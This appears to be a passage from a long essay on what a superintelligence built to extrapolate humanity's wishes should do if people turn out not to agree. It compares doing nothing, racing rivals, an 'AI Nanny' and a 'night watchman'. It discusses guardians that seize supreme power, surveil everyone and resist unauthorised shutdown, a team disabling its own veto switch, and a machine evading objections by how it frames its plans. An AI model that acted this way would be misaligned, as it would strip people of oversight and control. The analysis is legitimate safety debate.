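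The system could also offer treatment for ageing only to those who ask for it. People who accept ageing could go on ageing, though they would have to live among people who had been treated. This favours individual choice over the view that the length of human life concerns everyone, but it overrides people's wishes far less than forcing treatment on everybody or withholding it from everybody.

A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of a pair's young survive to breed. The rest are eaten, starve or die in some other way. If even a small share of these animals can suffer, wild animals may suffer far more in total than farmed ones. Preventing this would mean rebuilding food chains across the planet. Some people would see that as a rescue and others as the destruction of nature, and they might still disagree even if they knew all the same facts.

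Asking the victims won't work, since CEV extrapolates the wishes of living people only. Arbital offers some protection to animals that humans mistreat. It argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so even a small group that strongly objected should be decisive. This argument may not extend to wild animals, since people may feel strongly on both sides. The protection also depends on the system acting on the result. A minority can block an action that a CEV system was going to take, but if the system abstains from everything, the farms keep running and the minority has nothing to block.

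The largest figures are the least useful to a critic of inaction. People dispute how much the deaths of more than 80 billion farm animals matter, and they would dispute an intervention in the wild even more. The case against inaction is strongest for the 4.9 million young children who die, and above all for the 100,000 or more whom malnutrition kills directly.

### Help that costs people their liberty

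Defenders of restraint can accept all of this about the child and still reject step 2. Help from a superintelligence may lead people to stop running their own lives, a harm that death statistics don't measure.

Yudkowsky's example is Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands". Its robots exist to serve people. They protect human life and prevent pain and distress but disregard liberty, and people end up with nothing to do that the robots consider safe. Yudkowsky regards humanity's future in such a world as lost, even though its people are alive and well looked after.

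He explains the danger with a simplified picture of human values as a sum:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Suppose human values were a list of 245 terms, a number chosen only for illustration, with each term standing for something that moves people, such as comfort, love, mischief or self-reliance. If designers give a machine only the first ten terms, it will sacrifice the other 235 whenever that helps with the ten. "Prevent suffering" is an even shorter list. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to avoid this problem by consulting everything that people care about, but a system in its fallback has no such result to consult. Designers who have it relieve suffering anyway are again giving it only a small part of what people value.

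Yudkowsky would want the system to show a good deal of restraint even if the procedure succeeded. He guesses that people would want a small set of background rules they could learn and understand, rather than a machine that managed the details of their lives. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't yet made, he wants the system to keep the options open and wait. He also worries that if people could see its reasoning, they might ask it for answers when they should be inventing their own philosophies. A defender of inaction can argue that if this much restraint is right when people agree, the system should hold back further when they don't.

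Samantha Atkins, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's, put a stronger version of the worry to him when she wrote that even a successful rescue would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not fix for itself. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and donors are human and meant the problems to be fixed, so this would count as humanity solving its own problems, if on a very abstract level. This reply is weaker when the search for agreement has failed, because the intention then belongs to a small team and much of humanity may never have shared it.

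The appeal to liberty is a strong argument against compulsion, constant supervision and machines that take over work people want to do themselves, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Yudkowsky once ruled out even the smallest interference without consent, and later gave up that certainty because so much of human life consists of people affecting one another without asking. Death also ends self-direction. A child who dies at two loses every decision she would have made, while offering a vaccine that her parents are free to refuse restricts anyone's liberty very little.

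A designer persuaded by both sides would want a system that delivers the vaccine and leaves people to run their own lives. To build it, the designer has to draw a line between help like the vaccine and help that takes over people's lives, and write that line into the fallback before people have agreed on where it should be.

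## The case that inaction leaves the field to rival developers

A team that switches off its own superintelligence does not stop rival developers (other companies, states or groups able to build a comparably powerful system). The research behind the first system still exists, the chips are still for sale, and others still hope for the profit or military power that motivated the first project. If a rival launches a system a year later without thinking through its goal, the first team's shutdown may not have protected anyone.

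Yudkowsky was already worried about rival developers in 2004. He thought any one careless "dabbler" was unlikely to succeed, but there were many of them, and cheaper computing kept reducing the skill they needed. He argued that more computing power helps people build AI by trial and error but doesn't help them make it safe. He thought bright, well-meaning researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital were far more likely than terrorists to succeed first. He also complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong, and a builder who never asks that has no reason to write a fallback.

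His claim that refusing to launch leaves humanity no worse off can still be true if the rivals would have existed anyway. But the project may have helped to create them, since a team that gets close to superintelligence shows investors and governments that it can be built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, induces others to race to superintelligence by racing itself. If so, a team that races for years and then stops may leave the world more dangerous than it was before.

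A superintelligence that abstains, unlike one that has stopped running, could see a rival team buying chips, predict roughly when that team will launch, and probably find a way to prevent the launch, but under its fallback it lets the launch happen.

Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in an accident caused by a rival developer, but as with the food convoys, they may still reject every remedy. Half of them, for example, might refuse to let a machine inspect their country's data centres.

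A system that does nothing might protect people for a while by accident, because rival developers who don't know how it will behave may hold back for fear of it. That protection ends when they learn that it will do nothing, or when one of them builds a system strong enough to disable it.

### How quickly the risk adds up

Suppose rivals launch superintelligences at an average rate of *λ* a year, and a fraction *d* of the launches are disastrous. If the launches are independent of one another, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

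$$1-e^{-\lambda d T}$$

As an illustration, let rivals launch at a rate of 0.5 a year, or one launch every two years, and let one launch in five be disastrous. Over five years the chance of disaster is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. Nobody knows the true values, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Rival launches | Share that are disastrous | One year | Five years | Ten years |
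|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 1 in 5 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| One every two years | 1 in 20 | 2% | 12% | 22% |
| One every two years | 1 in 5 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Two a year | 1 in 5 | 33% | 86% | 98% |

A team that has found no agreement has to compare these figures with the risk of acting anyway. Suppose a later attempt, made after more work, would have a 90% chance of going well. If the team has to wait five years and faces a 39% risk in the meantime, the chance of a good ending is 0.61 × 0.9, or about 55%. Launching now on doubtful agreement would be better if its risk of disaster were below 45%. If the later attempt is only a year away, that limit falls to about 19%.

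The 39% figure is probably too high even if its inputs are right. The formula treats each launch as an independent risk, but the first superintelligence that works might prevent all later launches. In that case only the first launch matters, and the five-year risk is 0.2 × (1 − *e*<sup>−2.5</sup>), or about 18%. The risk is also about 18% if "one in five" reflects doubt about a method that all the rivals share, because then either all their launches would fail or none would.

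Disaster can also become less likely when only the careful builders stop. Suppose four launches in every five come from careful builders, whose launches go wrong one time in ten, and the fifth comes from a careless builder, whose launches go wrong six times in ten. On average, one launch in five is disastrous. If all the careful builders stop, launches fall from one every two years to one every ten, and the chance of disaster over five years falls from 39% to 26%. The risk falls because the careful builders no longer add their own accidents, even though the careless ones are as dangerous as before.

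Careful builders who stop would increase the danger only if launching their own system would have prevented careless launches by others. The rival argument can therefore justify launching only a system that would restrain other developers. A system that is launched on little agreement in human wishes, and that cures diseases but leaves other laboratories alone, adds its own risk to theirs.

### How long a lead lasts

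A team that stops doesn't face this risk until a rival catches up. Nobody has measured how long that would take with a superintelligence, but there is evidence for the AI models of 2026.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

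Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may do better on tests they can see, so public scores may make followers look closer than they are.

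Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In the same passage, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

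The delay may have postponed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. The same modelling gives a larger effect for a rule that a company must wait 14 days before using each new AI model in its research. Following that rule throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

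These figures describe current models, and a lead in superintelligence could be much shorter or much longer. It would end immediately if someone stole a copy of the weights. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so public results may not show how far ahead a leader is or how close a secretive rival is.

On the other hand, trailing developers often learn from the leader. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies began to fall behind when Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a technique called distillation. A team that never releases its superintelligence gives rivals no outputs to train on, so its lead might last longer than those of today's companies.

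If the lead is six months and rivals start launching at the illustrative rate only after that, the risk falls from about 10% to 5% for a team that waits one year, but only from 39% to 36% for a team that waits five. A six-month lead would therefore cover a short second search for agreement, but little of the nine-year wait that Bostrom's model recommends when the starting risk is 50%.

### A limited AI first

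Arbital's plan is to put off CEV until a more limited AI, a "Task AGI", has ended the immediate danger by carrying out a "pivotal act" for its operators. This plan is also an answer to the rival argument.

CEV would be a bad first project in any case. A system that pursues an open-ended mission on its own is harder to make safe than one with a set task. The goal is also recursive, since the system has to work out, among other things, how people would want it to work out their wishes. Terms like "know more" depend so heavily on human values that the builders might have to teach the system to understand what they mean by an instruction before telling it to carry out CEV. According to Arbital, people would probably not get all this right the first time they built something smarter than humans.

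Suppose that, in the illustration, a limited AI cuts rival launches to one every fifty years. The five-year risk then falls from 39% to about 2%. The limited AI could itself cause a disaster, but it would be worth using if the chance of that were below about 38%.

This plan accepts the argument about rival developers, since the project can safely stop later only because it has already taken the drastic step of halting other projects. The people behind those projects may object that no one consulted them.

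A system also can't reliably shut down every bad AI project without some definition of a bad one, as Thomas Cederborg and Chi Nguyen point out in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis*. Whoever writes that definition settles part of what CEV was supposed to find out, and may lock it in. If the system leaves the judgement to people instead, they may misjudge which projects are dangerous. A guardian that blocks rival systems indefinitely would have this problem for as long as it ran.

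### When the Last Judge keeps saying no

The case for stopping gave a Last Judge the power to veto a launch, but Cederborg doubts that builders who fear a rival would respect the veto. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he describes a sensible team whose off switch is controlled by an extrapolated version of some person and keeps triggering. The team has good reason to fear that a rival is about to launch an AI with a goal known to be far worse than extinction. It can find nothing wrong with its own AI's goal, so it concludes that the switch is probably faulty, disables it and launches.

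Some invented numbers show how reasonable the team might be. Say it thinks there is a 5% chance that its goal is bad and, separately, a 10% chance that the switch is faulty and blocks everything. A working switch blocks only a bad goal. Once the switch has blocked the launch, the chance that it is faulty rises to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

The team learns nothing new by trying again, because a faulty switch would block the launch every time, and so would a working switch faced with a bad goal. The switch is probably broken, as the team thinks. But the chance that the goal is bad has also risen, from 5% to about 34%, and the team is about to launch with no safeguard left. If the team thinks a terrible launch by a rival is more likely than that, going ahead may still look safer.

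Rivals give stopping worse consequences and make a team less likely to stop when it should. The builders could make the switch impossible to disable, but then they could never repair it if it were faulty.

Cederborg's remedy is to study proposed goals for flaws long before anyone is in this position. A team that knew every available goal was bad wouldn't launch one hoping the switch was broken. It might instead try to prevent the rival's launch another way, even if that was expensive or less likely to work. Studying the goals wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, but it would remove the main reason for overriding the judge, which is that nobody can see what the judge is objecting to.

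### Pressure from inside

Cederborg and Nguyen argue that even a limited AI that halted every outside project might not remove the need to hurry, because the people in charge of it could still have their own reasons to rush.

In one scenario, a coalition of governments that are normally adversaries can use the AI only by consensus. One member country has an election coming, and the likely winner would leave the coalition. Even well-informed and well-meaning members might then decide to launch a fully autonomous superintelligence, with the best goal anyone has proposed so far, before the coalition collapses and they lose the power to stop competing projects. Some leaders might also want the important decisions made before their own terms end.

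Giving control to a global electorate wouldn't solve this. Suppose 55% of voters favour one goal for the superintelligence, and their share is shrinking by a percentage point a year. They will lose their majority in about five years, so they have a strong reason to launch before then, even if nobody has finished checking the goal.

Success with the limited AI could also make its owners overconfident. They might assume that the method that controlled it would also work on an autonomous superintelligence. If they were wrong, they might find out only after the launch.

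These examples show that a limited AI provides limited time, though possibly far more than a team gets by simply stopping. A coalition that holds together for four years has eight times as long as a lone team with a six-month lead.

Internal pressure is likely to be worst when extrapolated wishes are known to conflict, because each faction can then see what it will lose when another takes power. Failure to find agreement was supposed to be a reason to stop, but it would give whoever held power at that moment a reason to launch.

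### Agreeing to slow down

RogerDearnaley uses odds to explain why a safety-minded company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance of things going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the others will go ahead regardless, stopping alone would, by its own estimate, make a good outcome less likely.

But every developer can make the same calculation about itself. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three will go ahead, and at least two of them are wrong about being the safest. If the others stop too, a company is no longer choosing between its own rushed attempt and a worse one by somebody else, so the argument about rivals is a much weaker objection to stopping together than to stopping alone.

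In 2026, several people proposed ways to slow AI development jointly. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called for a slowdown in September and presented his November essay as a sequel. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and democratic governments to manage the pace of development with industry. Under his proposal, the United States would also seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

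He also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks it falls far short. The project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so any deal probably has to include China.

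The project would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The project would resume work only if China's government seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz also argues that competition with China leaves room for caution. He agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to slow China down, and that the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

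Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. If a few extra months would be enough, a leading country could slow down without losing its lead. Resolving a failed search for agreement would probably take longer. Engineers can improve the security around a model's weights in six weeks, but if people would still disagree after learning more and thinking longer, a few more weeks are unlikely to help. A team that stops for this reason would need the kind of long international pause that Lifland wants.

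Any such deal would be difficult to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic's delay was a real pause, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Evaluators inside the companies could help. The deal would also have to cover the release of weights. Given the gaps measured in 2026, if the leading companies paused for a year while others kept training and publishing open-weight models, anyone with enough chips might be able to download and run a model as capable as the paused systems before the year was over.

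Even a far from perfect deal could be useful. In the illustration, halving both the number of rival launches and the share that are disastrous would lower the five-year risk from 39% to about 12%.

The timing of an agreement to pause matters too. Yudkowsky thought that rival projects with enough moral caution could probably agree that they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and cooperate until they found out. Arbital likewise predicts that people will find it easier to agree on a shared procedure before it has produced an answer, and suggests setting up commitments and checks in advance. Developers who waited until after a failed search to negotiate a pause would already know that they had something to fight over.

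## The case for acting only to prevent catastrophe

A superintelligence that does nothing would let malnourished children die and let careless rivals launch their own systems. Someone who objects to both outcomes may still not trust it to improve the world when it has found no wishes that people share. Minimal intervention is a compromise in which the system prevents the catastrophes on a list and otherwise leaves people alone.

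The outcome then depends on which catastrophes are on the list. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV describes "emergency first aid" for civilisation. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would look after humanity for up to 200 years. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposed one that would mainly keep the peace between countries (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Goertzel and Neyman both wanted a guardian that would keep people safe while they worked out what to do next. Neither was writing about a failed search for agreement, but designers could use either machine as a CEV system's fallback.

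### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky guesses that people would want a CEV system to settle for solutions that are good enough across the range of things they might turn out to want. The system would give civilisation first aid without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. He never lists the emergencies it would act on, but they would be the ones people's extrapolated wishes mostly agree on preventing.

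Aiming only to prevent catastrophe makes prediction easier. A system would need to know people's wishes in detail to plan everyone's future, but it can know very little about them and still predict that they don't want to die in a plague. Yudkowsky suggests that even a crude model of people, built from very little information, might get some of these predictions right.

His rule that it takes less agreement to block a future than to bring one about also depends on how narrow the future is. The narrower the set of futures the system wants to avoid, the less agreement it needs, whereas steering people into a narrow set takes more agreement the narrower the set is. He gives no figures, but the measure behind his limit of three tries gives a rough idea of the difference. If a hundred futures are equally likely, choosing one of them and ruling one of them out take, in bits of control,

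$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2 \frac{100}{99} \approx 0.014$$

so steering takes over 450 times as much control as blocking. The advantage disappears if the system keeps blocking futures one after another. By the time it has ruled out ninety-nine, it has chosen the hundredth, and the bits add up to the same 6.6. Designers who want a low threshold for blocking therefore have to count the prohibitions together.

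Catastrophe may not be narrow, either. If sixty of the hundred futures end in disaster, ruling them all out takes about 1.3 bits, and the rule, read literally, would require more agreement for this than for ruling out a single future. It would be odd to demand more agreement because disaster is more likely. It might be better to measure narrowness by how much a ban interferes with what people want to do. A ban on releasing engineered plagues interferes with hardly anyone, while a ban on building superintelligence interferes with large companies and governments.

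It isn't always clear which wishes count as wishes to block something. Half of humanity might want the system to block a cure for ageing, and the other half might want it to block deaths from ageing. If opposition counts against both wishes, they cancel out and the system does nothing about ageing. If each wish needs only a low level of support, the system is told to do both, which is impossible.

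Emergency first aid is also part of what a CEV system would find, so it can't fully replace a failed search. If the search failed almost completely, the system might still find a few shared wishes for protection, and those might be enough, but a total failure would leave it without them.

Designers who want protection in that case have to write the list themselves. Yudkowsky predicted that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the system to enforce, he would get at least three wrong.

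### The AI Nanny

Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that stopping technological progress was impractical. He expected each advance to let smaller groups do more damage with less money and skill, and he thought governments were already too slow to keep up. He also doubted Yudkowsky's plans, which he said would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. He therefore suggested first building a "mildly superhuman" system to keep the planet under control for a while.

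Mildly superhuman means roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control over a vast number of robots, and would be connected to robot factories and self-driving cars. Its goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to give up its control to a smarter AI within 200 years;
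- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to block any technology that could stop it from pursuing the rest of its goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people, told beforehand, would oppose because of its results;
- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misreading its goals.

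The mandate against disease, death and scarcity goes well beyond preventing catastrophes. It covers nearly everything in the case against leaving suffering in place, including most of the 63 million deaths a year. The word "involuntary" leaves some room for disagreement, since people who accept ageing could still choose to die of it.

The inhibition against unpopular actions, which looks like the main protection for people who disagree with the Nanny, applies only when a strong majority objects. If a strong majority means two thirds, and half of humanity opposes a cure for ageing, the Nanny's mandate still requires it to supply the cure. The more evenly people are divided, the less this clause restrains the machine, so it would rarely restrain a system that falls back on the Nanny's goals because people agree on so little.

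The clause has other weaknesses. Commenting on *LINK*, Althaus's (2011) LessWrong post about the proposal, jimrandomh pointed out that whether people object to an action depends largely on how someone presents it. The Nanny could choose the presentation, divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking steps, or do things too complicated for anyone to object to. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

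Goertzel limits the Nanny's term to 200 years because he thinks a permanent constraint on new technology is undesirable. He admits that the number is arbitrary. If researchers learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, people must wait another 180, but he doesn't mind this much because the Nanny would be keeping them alive and comfortable. If nobody has solved the problem within 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that holds back the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, "eternally".

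Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, doubted that the term would ever end. He pointed out that Britain's income tax has been a temporary measure since 1842, expiring and being renewed every year. Unlike Parliament, the Nanny would have the handover among its goals. But its intended replacement, a more intelligent AI, is also a threatening technology, and jimrandomh couldn't see how the Nanny would let people develop one. Carl Shulman suggested reading the ban as covering only unauthorised or unsupervised work, which would mean the Nanny had to supervise the building of its own replacement.

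Goertzel himself calls the Nanny odious and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but thinks people need. He answers only "Oops" to one objection he lists, that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

### The night watchman

Neyman, who works on AI alignment, takes the name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps the monopoly on force needed to do so. Neyman applies the idea to relations between countries. He imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, with only a year or two between a time when humans still control most important decisions and the arrival of a superintelligence. He also assumes that developers have basically learned how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals.

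The watchman's first duty is to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus. Neyman expects it to do this mostly by warning people. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Countries would still handle one-off murders and other small-scale crimes themselves.

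To keep the peace, the watchman has to watch for threats as unintrusively as it can. It also has to stop anyone from building a comparably powerful system that might work against it, either by preventing the training or by auditing the result. This needn't hold other AI back permanently, because the watchman would keep improving itself and could safely allow more capable systems as it did.

In the longer term, the watchman would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. To show why, Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other great powers all its territory in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way except Earth. He thinks people today would rightly ignore it, since the signatories didn't speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. The watchman would also try to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as dictatorships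 that use AI to make themselves permanent, and to stop extortion in negotiations.

Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the world's major powers. A court-like panel could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could simulate a panel or work out a fair bargain between the powers. The rules shouldn't name the United States or China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years.

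### Comparing the lists

| | Emergency first aid | AI Nanny | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Emergencies that extrapolated wishes mostly agree on preventing | Disease, involuntary death, scarcity, and technologies that threaten its work | Invasion, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism, rival superintelligences, early claims to space, lock-in, extortion |
| What it permits | Whatever people choose to do with their future | Whatever doesn't threaten its goals | Small crimes, ordinary politics, a voluntary world government, AI systems it judges safe |
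| How it may protect itself | Not specified | Blocks threatening technologies and resists changes to its goals | Blocks or audits rivals, resists unauthorised shutdown, improves itself |
| Who can change it | Extrapolated humanity | Nobody directly, though people can suggest that it has misread its goals | The major powers, by consensus |
| When it ends | When extrapolated humanity prefers something else | Within 200 years | When the major powers retire it |

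Disease is on Goertzel's list but not on Neyman's. Under the watchman, 4.9 million young children would continue to die each year unless people prevented it. People would have better tools than they do now, because the watchman would allow other capable AI systems to work on medicine, so fewer people would die than under complete inaction. Leaving out disease is still a choice about what counts as a catastrophe. The watchman would act against a war but not against pneumonia, even though few wars kill 4.9 million children in a year.

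The watchman would also leave a one-off murder to the police. This limits surveillance, since spotting an army takes far less watching than spotting every potential murderer. Goertzel's wording, by contrast, gives the Nanny a mandate to help abolish involuntary death, which includes murder. The Nanny would therefore have a reason to watch everyone, and both the machine and the people who wrote its goals would have to decide how much privacy to give up to save a life.

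Genocide is on Neyman's list even though a government may commit it entirely within its own borders. To stop it, the watchman would have to overrule that government on its own territory, which it forbids any other country to do. It would also have to decide when murders that the state should handle have become a genocide that the state is committing. A reader of Neyman's post asks what would happen if the persecuted group tried to secede. If the watchman stopped the killing but defended the old border, the survivors would remain under the government that tried to kill them, and if it supported secession, it would be changing the border itself.

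A government that oppressed its people without committing genocide might benefit from the arrangement, because no foreign army could remove it. The watchman's duty to prevent permanent AI-enforced dictatorship might cover the worst cases, but the watchman would then have to judge whether a government was permanent or only long-lived.

Taiwan shows that leaving a dispute off the list doesn't keep the watchman out of it. Neyman would prefer the watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion, but thinks the other powers might have to grant an exception that lets China take Taiwan in order to get China to agree. Without the exception, the watchman would defend Taiwan. If the rules didn't mention Taiwan, someone would still have to interpret them. The same reader asks what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, which would be an invasion if Taiwan counts as a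 separate country and might be ordinary policing if it doesn't.

Neyman is optimistic about such compromises because the American states reached one on their constitution, despite disagreeing about the slave trade, among other things. But the constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, and the people harmed by this compromise had no part in making it. A carve-out for Taiwan could likewise harm the people who live there if the major powers settled it among themselves.

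The options in the rows on changes and endings are no more neutral. A fixed term favours people who expect later generations to be wiser, and is risky for anyone who thinks the danger will last. Requiring consensus for changes favours whichever power likes the original list. Letting extrapolated humanity decide avoids both problems, but the superintelligence has already tried that method and found no agreement.

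The lists also differ on who can be a victim. A state could create millions of artificial minds and torment them without invading anyone, and no duty on Neyman's list clearly covers this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes digital beings that deserve moral consideration among the challenges that rapid AI progress will bring, alongside new weapons of mass destruction and a race for resources in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) goes further and includes astronomical suffering in its list of things to prevent.

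That proposal would put a guardian on every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star. The other harms it lists are wasteful races for resources and acts that could destroy the universe. Its argument for including such unlikely harms depends on scale. To use invented figures, if each of a billion settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand of them would. Forethought recognises that a list that is too broad and too hard to change may shut off moral progress, and that people will find ways around one that is too narrow.

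### How much of the original problem is left

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, according to *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). If so, builders who can make a safe Nanny could nearly make the more ambitious system, and no one should give an unsafe Nanny control of the world.

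Goertzel finds this implausible. He thinks it is much harder to keep an AI's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigns itself than to build a machine that never does, and the Nanny's inhibitions are there to avoid the harder problem. But jimrandomh, commenting on Althaus's post, replied that a fixed mind can still drift, because its goals contain terms whose meaning shifts as the world changes. "Scarcity" is one such term, since Goertzel's own list of things that should be plentiful includes computers, which nobody would have listed 200 years ago.

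Vladimir Nesov went further in the same discussion and suggested that a Nanny is harder to build than the system Yudkowsky wanted, because it raises much the same difficulties and its builders must also get a specific wish right. Neyman, whose watchman does improve itself, can't give Goertzel's answer and instead assumes that researchers have basically solved alignment.

This criticism is strongest against a Nanny built as humanity's first superintelligence. A CEV system that has searched for agreement and honestly reported finding none is already very capable, and its builders have got it to carry out a subtle instruction, so they have presumably dealt with much of what worried Muehlhauser and Salamon. But they still have to write the list, and the fallback would be a second goal that the system has never acted on. If they have tested the search thoroughly and the fallback hardly at all,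 they may launch a system that acts on the less reliable of its two goals.

Other critics say that if people can solve alignment, a guardian that only prevents catastrophe is too modest a goal. One of Neyman's readers suggests that people who could build a safe night watchman might do better to build a system that makes everyone flourish. This objection is weak if the superintelligence has already looked for agreement in human wishes and found none. People who can't agree on what they want are unlikely to agree on what flourishing is, though they may still agree that they don't want a plague.

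A simpler machine might carry less risk. Turchin and colleagues describe several levels of Nanny. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. It would protect people from careless rivals but do nothing about disease. They also suggest looking for a machine that is strong enough to control AI research but that people can still control.

### Power over everyone

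A guardian can't protect people from a rival superintelligence unless the guardian is more powerful than anything the rival can build. It must therefore gain supreme power and keep it, even if it acts to prevent only a few kinds of catastrophe.

Goertzel sees two ways for the Nanny to gain that power. One party could install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. Turchin and colleagues think installing it unilaterally could start a war. If an AI built in the United States had to stop another in China, that might be an act of war, and a government that saw such a machine coming might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions, but that a spectacular AI accident might change this.

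Neyman's answer is for the major powers to build the watchman jointly. They would first agree on its duties, then inspect its training to check that it had those duties and no hidden loyalty to any one power. He isn't sure this much trust is possible but thinks something half as good might be. If it isn't, the United States and China might each build a watchman, with the Chinese one overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing the rest of the world. This arrangement doesn't settle what happens when the two watchmen disagree about Taiwan.

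This protection would come too late if the builders of a CEV system worked alone and kept their fallback secret. Other countries would first learn about the guardian when it started stopping them. Builders who want the fallback to keep the peace would have to negotiate it with other countries before knowing whether the system will ever need it.

Several of Neyman's readers object to the power itself, however the watchman gets it. One says a global monopoly on violence is "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism", and would prefer several watchmen with separate territories, so people could move to whichever territory suited them. Another doesn't believe that anything can be in charge of the world and also leave it alone.

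This is a good argument for stopping, since a machine that is off has no power, but a weaker one for abstaining. Like a guardian, an abstaining superintelligence is the most powerful agent on Earth, and people would depend just as much on it continuing to follow its rules. The difference is that a guardian uses its power regularly and needs surveillance to do so.

One proposal is to use AI inspectors that look only for weapons such as engineered viruses. After each inspection, their operators would erase everything from the inspectors' memories except a report on whether they found any, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another reader replies that people would be right to distrust a promise to search only for weapons, because even if the searches began honestly, a government would be tempted to use them for something else. Forethought would probably oppose its own guardians without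 strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow list.

Correcting a mistake in the list could be very hard. Suppose five major powers must all agree to an amendment, and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a needed correction. The chance that all five do is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The real chance could be lower, because any power that benefits from the mistake has a reason to block the change. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about his own rules in 2004, noting that people can hardly remove a requirement to compromise if they have to compromise on how to remove it. An easier amendment procedure would let people fix mistakes sooner, but it would also let a temporary coalition turn the guardian against everyone else.

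### Losing influence in peacetime

People could lose control of their future without any of the events on the watchman's list, and the watchman would then have no reason to act. Companies might replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and officials might leave decisions to AI because it makes them better. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them. A reader of Neyman's post names this "gradual disempowerment" as a catastrophe that could still happen under enforced peace.

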